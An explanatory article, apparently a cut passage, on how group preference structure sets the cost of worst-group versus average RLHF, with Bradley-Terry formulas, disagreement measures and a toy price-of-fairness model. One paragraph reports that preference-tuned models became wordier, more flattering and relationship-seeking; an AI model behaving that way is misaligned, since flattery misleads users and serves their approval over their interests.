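# How the structure of disagreement between groups sets the cost of worst-group AI alignment

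## Worst-group training and what it can cost

Worst-group training, or maximin training, tunes a language model to make the least satisfied group of people as satisfied as possible. A group is a set of users, or of the paid annotators who stand in for them, whose preferences researchers treat as shared. Researchers may define groups by a trait such as country or find them by clustering people's choices. The usual alternative, average training, maximizes mean satisfaction, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Switching from average to worst-group training can leave mean satisfaction unchanged or lower it, and the size of the drop depends on how the groups' preferences conflict.

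### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers pursue both aims with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and it mostly governs style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can reasonably differ on these matters.

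The human input is simple. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn such picks into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward, an unobserved measure of how good a response is. The larger the difference in reward, the more predictable the annotator's choice. If the rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. The annotator has a 73% chance of picking the better response if the rewards differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3.

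The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is high whenever the rejected response scores close to the chosen one or above it. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Comparisons can therefore reveal how much more someone likes one response than another, but not how satisfied that person is with either. The point looks like a technicality, but it returns as soon as one tries to say which group is worst off.

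In the last step the language model, written $\pi$, learns to earn reward subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the one from the first step. The objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalizes this movement, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that the penalty is needed because the learned reward is imperfect, and a model that drifts too far may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. The best model under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by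 a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so it still chooses randomly among responses but favors those with high reward. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, starts from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so what follows applies to it too.

### What happens when annotators disagree

None of these equations has a term for the person who made the choice. Developers ordinarily pool all annotators and fit one reward model to the lot. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the annotators and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_g$. The pooled data then show the preference

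$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

and Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the paper that brought the worst-group objective into RLHF, show that a reward model trained on such data aims at exactly this average. If four fifths of annotators pick a response 90% of the time and the remaining fifth pick it 20% of the time, the reward model learns a preference of 76%, and the smaller group's view has all but disappeared. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly treat the training loss as a voting rule that nobody has openly chosen.

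*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) measured this effect in a model trained by standard RLHF. The model matched the judgments of its best-served preference group 56.2% of the time and those of its worst-served groups only 40.3% to 41.2% of the time. The overall agreement rate of 46.9% does not show this gap.

Pooled training is close to average training, but it averages people's choices rather than their satisfaction, and a choice carries little information about how much was at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average satisfaction. The paper's example is a chatbot that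 advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of users prefer other content 65% of the time, and the remaining 20% prefer the grant information 95% of the time. The pooled preference is 53% for the other content, so the reward model ranks it higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority's preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62 in favor of the other content, and the minority's to a difference of 2.94 in favor of the grant information. Weighted by group share, the average reward is slightly higher for the grant information. This comparison assumes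 that a unit of reward means the same thing to both groups, which is a big assumption.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and ask how much real users lose on average when a model serves that user instead. In the worst cases they construct, the loss is severe, and the KL limit makes it worse. Most experiments compare a worst-group model with an ordinary pooled one. If the pooled model already falls short of the best attainable average, the comparison understates how far the worst-group model falls below that best average, and may even show a gain.

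### Two objectives

Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central difficulty: should developers estimate an average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personal one, or some robust aggregate? More data cannot settle that. Write $S_g(\pi)$ for the satisfaction of group $g$, meaning the expected reward that model $\pi$ earns under that group's own reward function. Average training then solves

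$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_g w_g\, S_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and worst-group training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_g\, S_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Maximizing the minimum is an egalitarian idea that writers on fairness usually credit to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the economist Amartya Sen's discussion of the egalitarian rule, under which society should maximize the smallest utility anyone receives. The rule does not require equality, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, distinguishes it from objectives that penalize differences between groups' utilities. Making the better-off group worse off can reduce such a penalty, but it does not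 raise the minimum.

The worst-group objective requires a reward function for each group, so developers must know or infer who belongs to which group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a pipeline in which separate reward models replace the pooled one and the final step maximizes the lowest of the groups' rewards. The smallest of several numbers equals their weighted average under the least favorable weights, so worst-group training amounts to average training with weights that shift toward the group currently doing worst instead of following headcount. In principle, a group that makes up 2% of the population can end up with all of the weight. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) build their algorithm on this identity in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, using each group's training loss in place of its reward. They concede that the objective "might be overly conservative"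 and could degrade average performance.

### The price of fairness

The standard measure of that degradation comes from operations research, where planners divide scarce resources such as donor kidneys or airport runways. Let $A(\pi) = \sum_g w_g S_g(\pi)$ be average satisfaction, $\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}$ the model that maximizes it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{worst}}$ the model that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. The price of fairness is

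$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{A(\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}) - A(\pi_{\mathrm{worst}})}{A(\pi_{\mathrm{avg}})}$$

In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) credit the idea to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, and derive limits on how large the price can get. Suppose one group makes up 80% of people and another 20%, and satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1. If average training gives them 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.78. If worst-group training gives both 0.65, the average falls by 0.13, so the price is 0.13 out of 0.78, or about 17%. Both models must come from the same set of permitted models, such as all those within a fixed KL distance of the reference. Otherwise one may score higher merely because it was trained under a looser limit.

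The formula needs a zero point and a common unit, and annotators' comparisons don't provide either. Adding 10 to every score in the example changes no annotator's choice, but it lowers the formula's result from 17% to about 1%. Adding a constant to only one group's scores may change which group is worst off. According to Cao and colleagues, an analyst may rescale utilities so that every party has the same best attainable value if the utilities only represent preferences, but not if they have a meaning of their own, such as years of healthy life gained from a transplant or hours of delay for an airline.

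Satisfaction with a chatbot mostly resembles the first situation, and researchers either rescale it or use win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Both conventions are defensible, but they can hide how much each group has at stake. If every group is scored from 0 to 1, the well-off student's mild boredom with the Pell Grant counts as much as the poor student's loss of it. A price of fairness is therefore meaningful only to the extent that the scale reflects those stakes.

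### The gap to a group's own ideal model

A different quantity often passes for the cost of fairness. Let $F_g(\pi)$ be the satisfaction of group $g$ minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_g^*$ be the model that developers would obtain by training for that group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues define the alignment gap as

$$\text{gap}_g(\pi) = F_g(\pi_g^*) - F_g(\pi)$$

The gap is what a group gives up by sharing a model with others. The paper proves that under pooled training this gap cannot fall below a bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. This impossibility result, as the paper calls it, is a good argument against relying on a single reward model. It does not establish that worst-group training greatly reduces average satisfaction, because the result does not involve average satisfaction.

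The gap can be large even when the price of fairness is zero. Suppose two groups of equal size want exactly opposite things, so that whatever one gains the other loses. A shared model that satisfies each group half the time serves both far worse than separate models would, so both gaps are large. But no other shared model achieves a higher average, so the price of fairness is zero. A large gap is a reason to consider giving the groups separate models. The price of fairness matters once developers have decided to offer everyone the same model and must choose which one.

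### Two kinds of disagreement

Two groups might disagree about how long answers should be. One wants a couple of sentences and the other wants a thorough explanation, but both want the answer to be right. A response that opens with the short answer and puts the details underneath gives each group most of what it wants. Worst-group training would favor such a response, and average training might well favor it too, so little or nothing would be lost by using worst-group training.

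Suppose instead that the prompt asks whether assisted dying is wrong. One group wants the model to say yes, the other wants it to say no, and each considers the other's answer a serious failing. Both groups may tolerate a careful survey of the two positions, or both may see it as an evasion. If they see it as an evasion, the model can satisfy one group more only by satisfying the other less, and when one group is much larger, protecting the smaller one disappoints many people. How much worst-group training lowers average satisfaction therefore depends on how closely the disagreements among a model's actual users resemble each of these two cases.

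## Ways in which groups' preferences can differ

Groups can disagree in several ways, and a disagreement about the length of answers follows a different pattern from one about assisted dying. This section separates four simple patterns because they affect the price of fairness differently and the usual statistics often fail to distinguish them. The tables below give hypothetical rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, where larger differences in reward make choices more predictable.

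### Four structures

Two groups may rank every response alike and differ only in how strongly they care. Here both want a correct and clear explanation of how vaccines work, but group A has the stronger preference:

| Explanation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The best response for one group is also the best for the other.

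Groups may also care about different things. In the movie-review data that Chakraborty and colleagues used, a majority wanted positive sentiment and was nearly indifferent to length, while a minority wanted concise text and was nearly indifferent to sentiment. A stylized version looks like this:

| Review | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Long, negative | 0 | 0 |
| Long, positive | 2 | 0 |
| Short, negative | 0 | 2 |
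| Short, positive | 2 | 2 |

A short positive review fully satisfies both groups. In one experiment, however, a model trained on the groups' pooled preferences learned to write very positive text but not to keep it short.

Elsewhere groups agree on most comparisons and reverse on a few. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want secular comfort, but presumably all of them would take either reply over a curt or irrelevant one:

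| Reply | Religious users | Secular users |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort that affirms faith | 4 | 3 |
| Secular comfort | 3 | 4 |
| Curt | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

Only the choice between the two comforting replies divides them.

On a question such as assisted dying, finally, groups may oppose each other directly:

| Answer | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Usually wrong | 2 | 1 |
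| Usually acceptable | 1 | 2 |
| Always acceptable | 0 | 3 |

Opposition is rarely complete, since both groups would reject a garbled answer, but here it extends to every pair of coherent ones.

### Four measures

Let $p_g$ be the probability that a member of group $g$ picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The comparison is a reversal for two groups if $p_g$ is above ½ for one and below ½ for the other, and the reversal rate is the share of comparisons that are reversals. The rate ignores the strength of the preferences, so two groups that split 51–49 and 49–51 count as much as two that split 99–1 and 1–99. With a few dozen annotators per group, sampling error alone can produce the weaker kind of reversal.

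The margin, $|p_g - \tfrac12|$, measures the strength of a group's preference but not its direction, so two groups with equal margins may want the same response or opposite ones. It is also a poor guide to how much the group stands to gain or lose. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a margin into a difference in reward only if all members of the group have the same reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when reward functions differ, developers cannot learn a population's average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

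Chakraborty and colleagues measure what they call the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a choice between two responses this distance is simply

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\big(|p_1 - p_2| + |(1-p_1) - (1-p_2)|\big) = |p_1 - p_2|$$

and one can average it over many comparisons. It shows how differently two groups choose, but not whether they want different things. Suppose that every comparison in a dataset looks like this:

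| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one group that picks $y_1$ | 95% | 70% |
| Share of the other group that picks $y_1$ | 55% | 30% |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Margins | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Reversal rate | 0% | 100% |

A model that always gives $y_1$ pleases the majority of both groups in pair one, but no single response does so in pair two. Yet the groups' implied rewards differ more in pair one (2.94 against 0.20) than in pair two (0.85 against −0.85). A reversal is guaranteed only when the distance between the groups' probabilities is above 0.5, because they then cannot lie on the same side of ½. The impossibility result of Chakraborty and colleagues measures a group's distinctiveness by this distance, so it applies even to groups whose preferences never reverse.

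The last measure is the correlation between two groups' rewards across the responses to a prompt:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1)\,\mathrm{sd}(r_2)}$$

Adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change $\rho$, which is useful because comparisons do not determine that constant. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number does not change $\rho$ either, so it ignores differences in how strong the groups' preferences are. Responses that both groups rate as bad can also severely distort $\rho$. In the assisted dying example, $\rho$ is −1, but adding a garbled answer that both groups score at −5 raises it to 0.74, even though the groups still disagree about every coherent answer. The reversal rate is less affected, falling from 100% to 60%.

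Applied to the four examples, the measures give:

| Structure | Reversal rate | Mean distance | Correlation | One response best for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, different strength | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Different concerns | 1 of 6 | 0.38 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Few reversals | 1 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.90 | No |
| Direct opposition | 6 of 6 | 0.64 | −1.00 | No |

The movie reviews and the replies to grief have the same reversal rate. The movie groups look further apart by distance and correlation, yet a single response can completely satisfy them, but not the grief groups. None of the three statistics shows whether such a response exists, so one has to examine the responses themselves.

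The reversal rate depends on the candidate set, the responses that annotators see, as well as on the two groups. If annotators saw only the long positive review and the short negative one, the reversal rate would be 100% and the ideal response would never come up. The candidate set can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the language model that writes the candidates never produces a faith-affirming reply, the dataset can't reveal that some users want one. For their own survey, they curated model-written candidates by hand and offered a balanced response alongside one from each pole of a value dimension.

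### The shared part and the diverging part

All four structures fit into one formula. A low-rank reward model describes each response by a long list of numbers, $e(x,y)$, taken from inside a language model, and assumes that people judge responses along a small number of common directions. These directions are the columns of a matrix $V$. Person $u$ has a short list of weights $w_u$, one for each direction, and the reward is

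$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u, \qquad w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) introduced the split on the right. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone and produce the shared component of the reward, while $\delta_u$ is specific to one person. The same split works for groups, with $\delta_g$ in place of $\delta_u$.

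Suppose two responses differ by $s$ in shared reward, and two groups deviate from that difference by $+d$ and $-d$. Under the formula, the groups' preferences are $s+d$ and $s-d$, which have opposite signs exactly when $|d| > |s|$. The groups then prefer different responses, which is a reversal. In the grief example, the two comforting replies have equal shared reward, so a modest deviation is enough to cause a reversal. Both score 2.5 higher than the curt reply in shared reward, so a deviation of 0.5 cannot make a group prefer the curt reply. In the assisted dying example, all four answers have the same shared reward, so each group's preferences depend only on its deviations. Reversals should therefore be rare among responses of very uneven quality and more common among responses that are all good.

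Two people can also want opposite things, which a model with a single direction can represent only if it allows negative weights. LoRe, an earlier low-rank method, requires every weight to be zero or positive. With one direction, it predicted choices no better than chance on artificial data full of such conflicts. Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights and reached 89% accuracy with one direction.

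Eldagla and colleagues applied their method to two public datasets that record who made each choice: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. They tested how well the fitted rewards predicted choices not used in the fitting. On Community Alignment, the full model was right about 67% of the time, 3 points better than the pretrained reward model they started from. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On PRISM, a person's own fitted direction predicted that person's choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's did. As far as this method can detect, personal deviations add no predictive value beyond the shared component.

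The researchers compared the shared direction with eleven named concepts. After they removed what it inherited from the pretrained model, it still matched five: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. It did not match safety or values. The shared direction seems to reflect a preference for well-made answers, but the matches are weak, and diversity no longer matched when a different language model wrote the texts that defined the concepts. The personal part had no stable content to interpret.

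A null result like this might only mean that the method cannot detect group differences. To check, the researchers planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected two large groups that disagreed strongly and consistently. It might still miss weaker or rarer differences, especially in PRISM, where the typical participant contributed only 15 test comparisons. Reversals confined to a few political prompts would also barely change an average over all prompts.

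An experiment with real users supports this. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with several models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model tuned on their own earlier ratings over an untuned one, but it did only marginally better than a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. Both tuned models had become wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The shared component of people's preferences evidently includes some questionable tastes as well as quality.

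### When a 60–40 split is noise

Even the best of these reward models fails to predict about three choices in ten. Some of these errors may reflect real differences between people, and others may reflect inconsistent choices. The same ambiguity affects every margin. If 60% of a group's choices favor $y_1$, every member might lean slightly toward $y_1$ and waver, or 60% might firmly want $y_1$ while 40% firmly want $y_2$. Most members might also have no preference and guess because the interface requires an answer.

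Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases, however large the sample. Asking the same person twice helps a great deal:

| What lies behind the 60–40 split | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks $y_1$ 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick $y_1$, 40% always pick $y_2$ | 48% | 0% |
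| 20% always pick $y_1$, 80% guess | 48% | 40% |

With the choices coded as +1 and −1, the gap between the two columns equals half the variance, across people, of their average answer. A gap of zero means the split is noise, and a large gap means a lasting division. Asking twice does not distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, so the interface must also offer a "no preference" option. The proof treats a person's two answers as independent draws, but some people will remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes a group look more divided than it is.

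The few repeated judgments that exist suggest a lot of noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it gives some reason to distrust small margins.

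Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one PRISM annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 57% to the annotator having no real opinion and another 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Opinions formed on the spot were common on value-laden topics. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, possibly because such an answer can seem either fair or evasive. The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, so the percentages do not describe ratings in general. Demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were, which makes it less likely that noise in one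 group alone creates a false gap between groups.

Even when each person's preferences are stable, pairwise comparisons can hide how a population is divided. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare two populations that rank three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them $a$, $b$, $c$ and half rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise shares cannot distinguish a scattered population from two opposed camps. If people instead name their favorite of the three, each option gets a third of the votes in the scattered population, while in the divided one $a$ and $c$ get half each and $b$ gets none. Pairwise shares also don't show that $b$ is everyone's second choice in the divided population,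 which makes it a natural compromise response.

The paper proves that two standard measures of division, the variance of an option's rank and its "divisiveness", require data on choices among three options. Some populations match even on those choices and differ only in choices among four, and the same pattern continues for every larger number. Pairwise shares are enough under certain assumptions, such as that everyone's preferences fall away from a personal favorite along a single known axis, like left to right, or that preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings. But Plackett-Luce gives each option one strength for the whole population, so a developer who assumes it will mistake two camps with 50–50 splits for a population without strong views.

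The remedy takes fairly little work. An annotator can compare $a$ with $b$ and then the winner with $c$, and these two comparisons reveal a favorite among the three. The dataset must link both answers to the same person.

### Divisions inside demographic groups

Worst-group training gives each group a single reward function. If a group splits 60/40, that function leans toward the larger camp, and the smaller camp's preferences are lost, just as a minority's are in pooled training. Groups defined by country, age or politics run this risk because these traits predict opinions only loosely. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views account for about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. When language models simulate the respondents, the figure for gender roles rises to 60% or more. Experiments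 that use simulated annotators may therefore make groups look far more united, and further apart, than they are.

Nationality has similar limits. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, participants' preferred responses ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Scholars dispute whether values vary more within countries than between them (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which describes that dispute, compared the survey answers of some 50,000 people, nearly all in Europe, with those of ten language models. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in how closely people's answers matched the models' as 15 social traits combined, and the two together explained substantially more. Grouping people by country therefore misses much that education, income or religion would capture.

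How well a demographic trait predicts ratings also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographic traits, especially age, help to predict ratings of toxic comments but help little with ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. Groups can still disagree sharply about a single conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one that alluded to lynching, which 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called unsafe. Roughly a third of each group disagreed with their own group's majority. These shares are imprecise because the groups had only 23 and 25 raters.

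Before training a model on a demographic group's preferences, researchers can test whether its members share a distinct point of view. *GRASP* (2023) compares how much members agree with one another and how much they agree with outsiders. A group has a distinct point of view only if its members agree more with one another than with outsiders. High agreement on both measures suggests that the task is easy, while low agreement on both suggests that it is hard or ambiguous.

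The alternative is to group people by their choices instead of by demographic labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) computed how often each pair of annotators agreed on items both had labeled, then clustered those who agreed most. Across 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models trained on these clusters classified text better than models trained on majority votes or individual annotators' labels. But Belay and colleagues based the number of clusters on the smallest number of annotators that any item had, which was practical but unrelated to how many distinct groups exist. Their clustering algorithm, k-means, returns as many clusters as requested, even if the annotators differ only by noise.

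## How conflict, group size and stakes determine the price

In a simple example, two groups share one language model. The majority is a share $p$ of users, and the minority is the remaining $1-p$. The groups want opposite responses on a fraction $c$ of prompts, called contested prompts. On these, each group gets a satisfaction of 1 from the response it prefers and 0 from the other. On all other prompts, both groups want the same response and get a satisfaction of 1 from it.

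The fraction $c$ is the share of prompts on which the groups' favorite responses differ. It resembles the reversal rate, but that rate is based on comparisons, including those between responses that a well-trained model would never give.

### The basic result

Uncontested prompts pose no dilemma, so training only has to settle one number: the share $q$ of contested prompts on which the model gives the majority's response. The two groups' satisfaction is then

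$$S_{\text{maj}} = 1 - c(1-q), \qquad S_{\text{min}} = 1 - cq$$

and average satisfaction is

$$A = p\,S_{\text{maj}} + (1-p)\,S_{\text{min}} = 1 - c\,\big[p - (2p-1)q\big]$$

If the majority is larger than half, $2p-1$ is positive and the average rises with $q$. Average training therefore sets $q=1$, so the majority gets its way on every contested prompt, and the average is $1-(1-p)c$. Under worst-group training, raising $q$ above ½ hurts the minority and lowering it below ½ hurts the majority. The minimum is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, where both groups get $1-c/2$. The difference between the two averages is

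$$\text{loss} = \big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,c, \qquad \text{price of fairness} = \frac{(p-\frac12)\,c}{1-(1-p)\,c}$$

Counting winners and losers gives the same result. When training moves from average to worst-group, each member of the majority loses $c/2$ and each member of the minority gains $c/2$. The average falls only because more people lose than gain.

The price for several combinations is:

| Majority's share of users | 10% of prompts contested | 30% contested | All contested |
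|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 13.7% | 47.4% |

With an 80% majority and one contested prompt in ten, worst-group training lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.95 and raises the minority from 0.90 to 0.95. If every prompt is contested, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the minority rises from 0 to 0.50. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about spreadsheets and recipes is close to the first case, while one that people use only to argue about abortion is close to the second.

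The price also rises as the minority shrinks. Worst-group training gives a minority half of the contested prompts whether it makes up 5% or 40% of the population, so more people lose for each one who gains when the minority is smaller.

### Equal groups

The top row of the table shows that when the two groups are of equal size, the price is zero at every level of conflict, even when they disagree about everything. The average is $1-c/2$ for every value of $q$, so worst-group training can pick the even split without lowering the average.

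Each group still falls $c/2$ short of the satisfaction it could have from a model of its own, and serving the groups separately can recover part of that shortfall. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to train a system that adapts to the overlapping groups each user belongs to. They divided the satisfaction each group would get from its own best fixed lottery by the satisfaction it got. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same lottery.

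Nearly equal groups are in some ways the best case for worst-group training. If the majority has 51% of users and every prompt is contested, average training still decides every prompt in the majority's favor, because any majority is enough. Switching to worst-group training raises the minority from 0 to 0.50 and lowers the average only from 0.51 to 0.50. In the basic model, the method lowers the average substantially only when conflict is frequent and the groups are unequal in size.

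### A response that both groups can accept

Many contested prompts have a third option, such as a careful survey of the arguments on assisted dying. Suppose that on every contested prompt a compromise response is available that gives both groups a satisfaction of $m$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Average training compares the compromise, worth $m$ on average, with the majority's response, worth $p$, and picks the better one. Worst-group training compares $m$ with the ½ that each group gets from an even split. The loss becomes

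$$\text{loss} = c\,\max\big(0,\; p - \max(m, \tfrac12)\big)$$

With an 80% majority, a compromise worth 0.4 changes nothing, since both groups do better by taking turns. A compromise worth 0.7 reduces the loss per contested prompt from 0.30 to 0.10, and if every prompt is contested, it reduces the price from 37.5% to 12.5%. At 0.8 or above, the loss is zero because average training also produces the compromise.

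Worst-group training stops lowering average satisfaction once a compromise satisfies everyone at a level equal to the majority's share of users. If one response would fully satisfy 80% of users, average training will not produce a compromise that satisfies everyone at 0.79. With a 55% majority, a compromise worth 0.55 is enough to remove the loss. Large majorities thus increase the loss, because more people lose from an even split and a compromise has to be better before it wins on the average.

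A compromise worth exactly ½ has no advantage over an even lottery in this model. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three responses, which half the population values at 1, ½ and 0 and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. Their worst-group rule picks the middle response. But in that part of the paper they allow only one fixed response to each prompt, so the middle response is the only way to give both groups ½. A chatbot that can randomize gets the same expected satisfaction by choosing each extreme half the time. Users might still prefer the compromise, because a chatbot that condemns assisted dying in half its conversations and defends it in the other half would seem broken to many people. Expected reward does not measure this.

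*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Average satisfaction is the same, but the first is better under an egalitarian objective. Finding this compromise requires suitable data, because single anonymous comparisons cannot show which response has the broader appeal, just as they cannot explain a 60–40 split. The survey reports that under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the types of annotator and their shares, and therefore to optimize whatever objective the developer chooses. Response times may also help, since they partly reflect how strongly people feel.

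Ordinary pooled training can miss even an excellent compromise. Suppose one group is an 80% majority, a compromise is worth 0.9 to both groups, and annotators always pick the response they like better. The majority's response wins 80% of its comparisons against either alternative. The compromise wins 80% against the minority's response but only 20% against the majority's, or 50% overall. The pooled reward model ranks responses by overall win rate (their Borda count), so it puts the majority's response first, for an average value of 0.8. Worst-group training finds the compromise, whose value of 0.9 is also the highest attainable average.

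Halpern and colleagues describe pooled reward learning as generally favoring broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower support. That doesn't happen here because the annotators' choices don't show how strongly they prefer one response to another. If they chose less consistently, following the Bradley-Terry formula with these satisfaction values as rewards, the majority would often pick the compromise and it would rank first.

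### When one group has more at stake

The basic model gives both groups the same stakes. Now let the minority get $s$ instead of 1 when it receives its preferred response on a contested prompt, and still 0 otherwise. The majority's stakes stay at 1, and so does everyone's satisfaction on uncontested prompts. Worst-group training again equalizes the two groups, which requires

$$q = s(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

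and both groups get $s/(1+s)$ per contested prompt. Average training gives every contested prompt to whichever group has the larger total stake, $p$ for the majority or $(1-p)s$ for the minority. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = c\left[\max\big(p,\,(1-p)s\big) - \frac{s}{1+s}\right]$$

For an 80% majority this gives:

| Minority's stakes | Contested prompts that go to the minority, average training | The same, worst-group training | Loss per contested prompt |
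|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 80% | 0.60 |
| 1 | None | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | None | 33% | 0.13 |
| 4 | Any share gives the same average | 20% | 0 |
| 9 | All | 10% | 0.90 |

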